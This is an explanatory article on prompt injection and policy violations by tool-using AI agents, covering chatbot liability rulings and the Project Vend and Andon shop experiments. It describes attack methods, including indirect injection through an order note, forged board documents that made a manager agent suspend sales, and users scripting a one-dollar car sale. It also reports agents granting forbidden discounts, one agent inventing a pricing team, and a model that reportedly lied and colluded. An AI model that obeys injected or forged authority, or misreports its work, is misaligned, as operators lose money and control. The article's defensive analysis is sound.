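# Security of AI agents that take actions: prompt injection and policy violations in customer-service and tool-using systems

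## How an AI agent acts, and how it can be manipulated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change something outside the conversation. A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software reads part of that text as a request, called a tool call or function call, and carries it out. A model connected to a shop's order system can issue a refund this way, and one connected to a mailbox can send an email. Companies now use agents at service desks and in offices to reset passwords and read company records.

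The company that runs an agent, called the operator, sets rules for what the agent may do, for whom and under what conditions. These rules are the agent's deployment policy, and a policy violation is any action or disclosure they forbid. Some violations are mistakes, but agent security is mainly concerned with those that someone causes deliberately. The abuse of Meta's AI support assistant, for example, affected some 20,000 Instagram accounts.

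### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes an imaginary online shop built to test agents, with a complete policy, a database and the tools an agent needs to run the service desk. The shop is small enough that we can follow one request from start to finish. Suppose a customer wants to return a water bottle for a $54.04 refund.

1. Before any customer arrives, the operator writes the agent's instructions. They contain the policy and a description of each tool. In this shop the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and must refuse requests that concern anyone else. It must get a clear yes before it changes an order. A refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has.
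2. The customer writes that the bottle should go back, and gives a name and postcode.
3. The model outputs a tool call that requests the matching account, and then another that requests the order. The shop's software runs each lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads.
4. The order record shows the status "delivered", which the policy requires for a return. The model writes out the details of the return and asks the customer to confirm them.
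5. After the customer's yes, the model outputs one more tool call. It consists of the name of the return function, the order number, the item number and a payment method.
6. The shop's software runs that function, changes the order's status to "return requested" and passes the result back to the model.
7. The model writes a reply telling the customer that the return is under way.

The model's output in step 5 changes nothing by itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same division of labour, in which the model returns the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and the developer's application executes the code. A wrongful refund therefore happens only if the model requests it and the software carries it out. The guide also recommends a strict mode, which ensures that a tool call has the right form but not that a refund goes to the right person.

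### One sequence of text

The developer sees the refund conversation as a list of separate messages, each with a sender, but the model reads and continues a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's developer documentation, *Chat templates*, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Software joins the messages end to end and inserts markers to show where the user's and the model's turns begin.

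OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for its gpt-oss models, with a worked example about the weather. The operator's instructions, the list of tools, the user's question, the model's working notes, its tool call and the weather data form one continuous text, and the software sends all of it back to the model before the model writes its answer. In the refund case, the shop's policy arrives in the same string as the customer's pleading and whatever the order record contains.

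The markers also determine which messages take priority. In OpenAI's format, system messages rank highest, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and the output of tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Training makes the model tend to follow this ranking, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

There is some evidence that models identify who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds, rather than by its role label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal state, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and never put "tool" above 20 per cent. This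 confusion also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent hand over a private file, those that the model least mistook for a user's words succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and those it most mistook succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The four models are mid-sized, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest ones.

Even a model that obeyed every marker could not tell from the markers who wrote a piece of text, because they record only the channel through which it arrived. The marker on an order record covers both the shop's own data and any remark an outsider typed into the record. The marker on the user's messages covers whoever is at the keyboard, whether or not that person owns the account.

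### Direct manipulation and indirect prompt injection

In direct manipulation, which some papers call direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent tries to make it break its policy. For example, the customer may ask for a refund despite having already received one for the bottle, or despite not owning the account. To support the request, the customer may invent an emergency, claim to be a member of staff, or just keep arguing.

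An agent can also be manipulated when the customer is honest. In this example, the shop lets outside sellers attach notes to orders, and one seller's note contains both delivery details and an instruction to the agent about where to send the refund. The agent reads the note during an ordinary lookup in step 3. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material the agent reads. If the agent follows the instruction, the attack has succeeded. The seller never enters the conversation and doesn't need to know which customer's request will trigger the attack.

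Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user typing into the system. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages or emails, an outsider can attack other people's systems remotely by planting text where the model is likely to find it.

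An operator defending against direct manipulation knows that the pressure comes from the user, and has to establish whether that user is entitled to what they request. With indirect injection, the user may be who they appear to be, but any record, page or email the agent looks up might contain hostile instructions.

Both differ from jailbreaks that only elicit forbidden text, such as directions for making a weapon. In those cases the harm is in the text itself, so a person or filter that sees it has a fair chance of recognising it. A wrongful refund call has the same function name as a rightful one and the same sort of numbers after it. It is wrong because of a fact about the customer or the order, which may not appear in the call. The techniques overlap, since someone trying to talk an agent out of its policy can borrow from people who jailbreak chatbots. But a model that reliably refuses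 to discuss weapons can still refund an order to the wrong customer.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned users' code into something the machine could run, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the file.

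A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate powers for a person who lacks them. No component at Tymshare malfunctioned. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which file.

A refund agent is in much the same position. It has the shop's authority over every order but acts for one customer at a time. If it requests a refund on another customer's order, and the payment software checks only whether the agent may issue refunds, the refund goes through.

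An authorisation check would stop this. It is a test in ordinary software, outside the model, of whether this person may have this action done. A rule in the prompt is weaker because the model will probably, but not certainly, follow it. The shop that Yao and colleagues built uses both. For example, if the model names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the software returns an error regardless of what the customer argues in the chat.

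Before it changes anything, their code for exchanging an item checks that the order exists, that the shop has delivered it, that the items are part of it, and that the payment method belongs to the account on the order. It cannot check whether the person in the chat owns that account, because the function has no input for who is asking. The rule about identity, arguably the most important one in the policy, exists only as an instruction in the prompt. That is reasonable in a test of whether agents follow rules, but a live shop built the same way would be relying on the model's judgement to enforce the rule.

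Some rules would be easy to move into code. Yao and colleagues also wrote an airline policy that lets passengers cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it. A program could check this by comparing two times, yet the policy warns that the booking software does "not check these for the agent". Other rules depend on interpreting what a passenger says. The same policy lets the agent offer compensation only to a passenger who complains and explicitly asks for it, and it is hard to see what simple test would identify those passengers. Operators therefore have a decent reason to leave some rules to the model, but it is a poor one when the rule is simple and the action is expensive.

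Developers can also reduce the number of things the model can get wrong. OpenAI advises that if the application already knows which order the conversation concerns, the refund function should not ask the model for an order number, and the developer's code should supply it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because nobody can persuade the model to name a stranger's order if the model has no way to name one. Hardy came to argue for a similar remedy. Tymshare had patched its system with a new call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design in which the user would give the compiler a "capability" instead of a file name, which anyone can type. A capability is an object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it.

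### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

The phrase "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter in May 2022 and caught on that September, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed it as the name for something Riley Goodside had just demonstrated. Goodside had asked a model to translate a text, and a sentence inside the text had overridden that instruction. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programmers used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor could type something that the database would then run. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the input separately, so that the database never treats it as a command.

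Willison at first hoped for an equivalent in language models. Four days later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the first post calling the parameterised solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the models available at the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, went further and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and existing defences try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. An engineer who treats prompt injection as another SQL injection will look for a patch that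 ends it, and may well buy a product that promises one. David C prefers the confused deputy as a model, but adds that engineers could repair the older deputies, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the agent has, and should enforce limits in software outside the model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

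The argument is convincing about current models, but it is less clear whether it holds for all future ones. Ordinary models encode data and instructions the same way. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architectural change that encodes them differently, and reports that the model separates them better as a result. The separation is still imperfect, whereas a parameterised query separates the two completely. Other designs, including CaMeL, concentrate on limiting what a deceived agent can do. Even perfect separation would not prevent direct manipulation, because customers are supposed to give a service agent instructions, and the agent must still recognise the ones they are not entitled to give.

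### Cost and detection

The severity of an agent's policy violation depends on how much harm it causes and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a shop may be able to reverse a refund, but it cannot take back information in an email that a stranger has already read.

An agent's failure can also be harder to notice than a chatbot's. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can see it, but an agent's action and its reply are separate events (steps 6 and 7 in the refund) and may not match. The customer may be reading a polite confirmation while the money goes somewhere else. Someone checking the record of tool calls could then find the failure, if the operator keeps such a record. David C advises operators to keep one and to respond to failed calls in particular, since an attacker will probably need several tries and some may fail visibly before one succeeds.

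## Chatbots that could only talk: Air Canada and a Chevrolet dealer

A customer-service chatbot without tools can only produce text. It can give a false answer, and a determined visitor can get it to write something absurd, but it cannot issue a refund. Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly gave a passenger false information in 2022, and in 2023 a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into "agreeing" to sell a car for a dollar. These two cases provide a baseline for how much harm a system can do with words alone.

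### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the answer from a screenshot. The chatbot said that a passenger who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the airline's site, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

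Moffatt also called the airline that day. A representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that the representative mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. On 17 November Moffatt applied for the reduced rate.

Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative also pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal without a lawyer.

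Nobody had tried to trick the chatbot. It may not have been a language model, since Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. A scripted answer that nobody had checked against the policy would have done the same damage.

### The tribunal's reasoning

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The case is famous for that argument, though it is Rivers's reading of the airline's unexplained defence. He called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from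 a static page or a chatbot.

That settled whose words they were, but not whether the airline owed Moffatt anything. Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It was negligent in saying so.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

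Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, so most of the argument was about negligence and reliance. Air Canada said the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to believe the chatbot for the same reason, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing the full fare would apply.

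The finding of negligence has rather little support. Rivers held that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but the decision contains nothing about how anyone built, tested or monitored it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal the text, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. A company that submitted test records and the text of its contract might do better. A small-claims decision also carries little weight elsewhere. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court".

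Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (By the decision's own figures the damages should have been $20 higher. Two of its additions are out by $10 each, both to Moffatt's cost.)

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville and noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White wanted to see how general the chatbot was and asked it to write a Python program, which it did. White posted screenshots on Mastodon, someone else copied them to X, and other people went to the dealer's site to see what they could get the chatbot to do.

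One user offered a dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot accepted, calling this "a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies" in a reply quoted by Futurism. The wording was probably the user's own. Aharon Horwitz, who ran the chatbot's supplier, Fullpath, wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023) that users got the chatbot to "repeat after them to price a car at a dollar". No sale followed. Business Insider noted that the agreement was not legally binding, and Fullpath shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site.

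Fullpath first noticed an automatic alert about unusual traffic. Moments later, an employee shared a tweet about the prank, which the people responsible were publicizing themselves. The company could then read every request in its logs, and Horwitz said people "were at it for hours".

Horwitz counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and reported that 99 per cent of them failed. His figures imply an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the targeted violation) of about 1 per cent, or some 30 successes. The count comes from the chatbot's supplier, in a post that ends by offering a free trial, and it combines attempts to buy a car for a dollar with requests for poems, Python code and a recommendation to buy a Tesla. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI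 Chatbots* describes similar attempts elsewhere, which also failed.

Horwitz called the weekend a success, which is fairly reasonable for a chatbot that can only talk, since 30 silly replies caused a dealer some embarrassment. Thirty wrongful refunds in 3,000 attempts would be more serious, and a person could keep trying all afternoon until one was issued.

The buyer of the dollar car used what the previous section called direct manipulation, whereas Moffatt asked an ordinary question and believed the answer. Air Canada could have prevented its case by correcting one passage of text. Fullpath had no wrong price to correct and had to make the chatbot resist manipulation by its users. The buyer also has a much weaker legal position than Moffatt, because someone who told a chatbot what to say can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it.

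### Rulings since Moffatt

The closest successor to Moffatt is a German case. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify over its website chatbot, and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of 12 May 2026. In April 2025, the chatbot said in answer to a question that the company's two directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had trained as a specialist. The chatbot also gave them specialist titles that do not exist in reply to two further questions.

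Aesthetify offered a much fuller defence than Air Canada. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. It said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no such error. It also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would check its answers.

The court rejected all of this. It held that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to communicate with customers, and that the company had enough control over it to be responsible for its answers. The court's best evidence of that control was that, after the association complained, the company quickly added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The company could therefore have made these changes before launch. The court also doubted that customers distrust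 chatbots, and remarked that a company that believed this would hardly have installed one.

This ruling goes further than Moffatt. The court treated the false answers as the company's own misleading advertising, so the association did not have to prove negligence or produce a customer who had lost money. The company must stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it must pay €260 in costs. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and German decisions together suggest that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. It found no similar decision in the United States, although a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The German ruling may be overturned, since the court allowed an appeal to the Federal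 Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final in June.

The Hamm court expressly left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with slanted questions, as happened with the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot. No court has had to decide such a case.

A Chinese court has ruled on a similar case, in which a chatbot made a promise unprompted. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. When the user objected, the app promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that AI cannot make a binding offer because it "lacks the capacity for civil rights", as translated in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000,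 court says it doesn't have to pay*. The false information about the campus was not enough to make the developer liable either. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, and a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault.

The Hangzhou result is the opposite of Moffatt's, but the reasoning is similar. Rivers also required fault and refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. The main difference is that Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own refund policy to its own customer, whereas the Hangzhou app was wrong about somebody else's campus. On the Hangzhou reasoning, a claim to a one-dollar Tahoe would fail.

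### What limited the harm

In all these cases, the chatbot's words had no effect until a person acted on them. The Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2026) gave this as one reason for its decision in a customer's dispute with the bank Bunq. The customer wanted to stop a dubious company from collecting a direct debit, and the bank's chatbot suggested, among other options, moving the balance into savings. The savings account allowed two withdrawals a month. The customer ran into that limit three times, reported lacking full access to the money for more than two months, and claimed €8,159.66. Kifid rejected the claim because the chat log showed that the chatbot had mentioned the two remaining withdrawals straight after making the suggestion. It added that the customer, not the bank or the chatbot, had decided to move the money. A bank would find it harder to make that argument if its agent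 had made the transfer itself.

The company also usually has time to object. In 2026 a chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used car. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the chatbot had mistaken his loan balance for the price the dealer should pay. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports that a salesperson telephoned to withdraw the offer before any money changed hands, and said the dealer would pay at most C$20,000. The dealer went back to the higher figure only after CBC News got in touch, so it lost the difference because of bad publicity as well as the chatbot's message. It now lets only human employees present such offers.

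Air Canada had no such chance. Moffatt had bought both tickets by 16 November and first applied for the refund on the 17th, so the money had moved before the airline had any reason to look at the conversation. Moffatt could read the chatbot's answer throughout, but it looked like any other statement of an airline's policy, and Moffatt could not tell that it was false. Because the answer was visible text, Moffatt was able to keep a screenshot, and the airline could not deny what its chatbot had written.

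Even so, the need for a human to act limited the loss, though it protected the company far more than the customer. The loss could not exceed what Moffatt chose to spend, and Air Canada lost no money until a tribunal ordered it to pay, 15 months after the chat.

A chatbot at a small British shop came closer to taking an action. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, retells the owner's account, posted on Reddit in February 2026, of a customer who spent an hour persuading the chatbot to raise a discount to 80 per cent. The chatbot then produced a discount code, which the checkout rejected because the chatbot had no power to create a working one. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally honour what their chatbots promise,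 but concedes that this customer's conduct makes the case easier. The checkout served as the authorisation check here. An agent that sets real prices, as the one in Anthropic's AI-run shop did, could have issued a code that worked.

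## Anthropic's AI-run shop and its bargaining customers

In the spring of 2025, an AI agent set the prices at a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and anyone who worked there could message it to ask for a better deal.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, prints part of the agent's instructions. The instructions said that it owned a vending machine, that it should earn a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The printed part contains no rule about discounts and doesn't specify whose directions the agent should follow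 in running the shop.

Claudius could use:

- web search, to find products and suppliers
- an email tool, to ask Andon for physical work and to write to wholesalers
- notes, because the shop's whole history was too long for the model to read at once
- Slack, the office messaging program, to talk to customers
- the checkout system, to change prices

Claudius's email tool could not send messages to the outside world. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler. Claudius therefore needed a person to buy or deliver anything, but it could lower prices by itself.

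### Discounts on request

Employees asked for discounts over Slack, and Claudius gave out many discount codes. It then let other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. These heavy metal blocks became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and the shop's net worth fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch to sell at a loss.

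Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. When one of them pointed out that employees were 99 per cent of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The announcement was only a message, and nothing in the checkout prevented further discounts. The promise may have dropped out of the text the model was reading, or a new request may have outweighed it. Anthropic's report doesn't establish which happened, though it lists memory among the agent's substantial problems.

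Claudius also lost money without any pressure from customers. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that stocked it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

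Employees also asked for sensitive items and for instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. A model can evidently be good at refusing dangerous requests even if it is poor at protecting a shop's money. Anthropic guessed that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to users' requests, and that stronger instructions and better tools would correct much of this.

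### A Cybertruck for a dollar

By August 2025 Andon had seven machines, using six different models, in the offices of AI companies and related firms. They had more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's staff, and that giving discounts against explicit instructions was a common mistake.

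One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost a dollar, including special orders. When asked, it said this covered a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered a thousand of these credits for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay with the credits being bought. The agent's running total showed that the customer still had $48,987 to spend.

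Andon calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the loss was only on paper. When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It then asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the orders. The agent had promised a vehicle it could not deliver, as the dealer's chatbot did when it "sold" a Tahoe for a dollar.

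Andon found that an agent often got back on track when Andon's staff or a well-meaning customer reminded it about profit. This isn't very reassuring, because the reminders and the manipulation both worked through messages to the agent, and the next customer could manipulate it again the same way.

### Seymour Cash

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes a much better shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Anthropic rewrote the instructions but did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add any new defence against manipulation.

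The new tools mostly gave Claudius information it had lacked. It could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and suppliers, and check prices in a web browser. It could also create payment links, which let it collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for goods, so that it would always have to ask a person before buying anything.

Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of any new product someone requested before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, and both were more realistic.

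A second agent, Seymour Cash, then became the "CEO" of the business. It had a tool for setting Claudius's targets and could approve or refuse financial decisions. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. After Seymour arrived as manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. These figures overstate how effective Seymour was. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up all the revenue, whereas a discount would have given up only part.

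Anthropic concluded that the procedure was among its most effective changes and that the CEO was not much help, and may even have been a hindrance. It says the CEO helped little because both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. That seems right, since a second agent's review adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the first.

The effects of the other changes are harder to separate. Anthropic altered the model, instructions, tools and management of one business over several months, without clearly separating the phases and with no unchanged shop for comparison. Anthropic also admits that its employees, who were the shop's customers, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have reduced discounts under any manager.

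The customers had moved on to other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

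The oddest case began with a vote on what to call the new CEO. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without offering evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

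### The newsroom

When its own staff lost interest in tricking the agent, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the setups from both phases. In *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Wilkins describes what happened at the reporters' kiosk, which opened with a balance of $1,000. At first a person approved each order, but later the agent could spend up to $80 on an order without approval.

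It began firmly, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then some 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded the agent over about 140 messages to hold an "economic experiment", two hours in which everything in the machine was free. Another employee then convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke company policy, and prices went to zero. Others talked it into ordering wine, a live fish and, in the end, the PlayStation. (A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so presumably a person approved that order, though Wilkins doesn't explain it.)

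Seymour stopped the free promotion. Long came back with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's power to make decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Seymour resisted at first, then gave in, and everything was free again. The organisers ended the trial after three weeks.

Wilkins reports that the shop was about $1,000 in debt by then. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the losses at over $1,000. Either sum is small, and the participants spent most of their effort finding out what the agent would do.

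Long got the free afternoon through patience, and the agent could have refused at any point by remembering that it was supposed to make money. Long's forgery was different because it gave the agent a reason to think that making money was no longer its job. The forgery was also aimed at Seymour, the manager Anthropic had added in the second phase partly to stop giveaways, so this was a failure of the improved setup.

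Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team, the group that tries to make its systems fail, called the trial "enormous progress". That claim is more convincing for finding suppliers and setting prices than for resisting customers. However, the 70 journalists who used the shop had permission to ruin it, and they probably tried harder and more often than workers in an ordinary office would. Wilkins does not say how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from his account. A real thief would have more to gain than the journalists did, and would be less likely to work in a channel that colleagues could read.

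### Shops in 2026

Anthropic's next experiment in the series involved a marketplace, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), while Andon continued running shops. In spring 2026, about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tested Vendo, an Andon agent meant to buy supplies for people attending a conference in Arizona. Vendo ran on Claude, according to Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026).

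One editor tried something close to Long's forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the editor had Claude write a letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior *Fortune* staff and telling Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused. This doesn't show that newer agents can recognize forged authority, because the request may have been for something illegal. Lichtenberg describes it alongside refusals to buy firearms and marijuana, and Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, was relieved that illegal goods were not so easy to get. If the letter supported a request of that kind, Vendo should have refused even if the letter had been genuine. A forged letter asking for free snacks would have been a better test, since Claudius also turned down requests for illegal goods in 2025, in the same weeks that it was giving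 away cubes.

Vendo's actual failure came when dozens of requests arrived at once, with no deception involved. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

Petersson told *Fortune* that in the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Andon has since opened its platform to other businesses, so it has an interest in that view. Results at Andon Market, its larger shop in San Francisco, are less encouraging. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers there, while human attendants greet customers and fill shelves. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September 2026 and found that Luna's original $100,000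 had shrunk to $60,000. The reporter complained that the shop had no customers and nothing useful to sell, and the loss doesn't seem to have come from theft.

### What a checklist can fix

These shops lost money through poor business judgement, eagerness to please, and deception about who was in charge. The same conversation can involve all three, but a required procedure or an approval affects each one differently.

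The procedure helps most with poor judgement. Claudius sold cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and a rule requiring it to check first addresses that mistake. But such a rule covers only mistakes that somebody foresaw. No step required either agent to check whether a contract for onions was legal.

The agent also has to remember the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy, which Luna had written and then forgotten. Operators cannot rely on an agent's own account of whether it followed a procedure, and the record of tool calls is better evidence. When Petersson asked one of Andon's agents, which ran on a small open model, who made sure that its prices were fair, it invented a pricing team that reviewed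 every change, and then supplied four names.

Better models should help here too. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. However, this score is a bank balance, so it does not isolate how well a model handles customers who lie to it.

Procedures do much less to restrain an agent that is eager to please. Claudius had already heard the argument against its discounts, agreed with it and announced that it would end them. Customers could have argued with another written rule too, and Andon's agents gave discounts despite such rules. Requiring approval helps only if the approver is less eager to please than the agent, and Seymour was not.

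A minimum price in the checkout software would hold however long the customer argued. The operator would also need to limit refunds and store credits, because the AI gave more of those when discounts became harder to get.

Another possible remedy is to push the model to care more about profit, but this may go too far and lead to dishonesty that operators presumably don't want. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a July 2026 TechCrunch post saying that Claude Opus 5 "lied and colluded" its way to success in a run of Andon's simulation.

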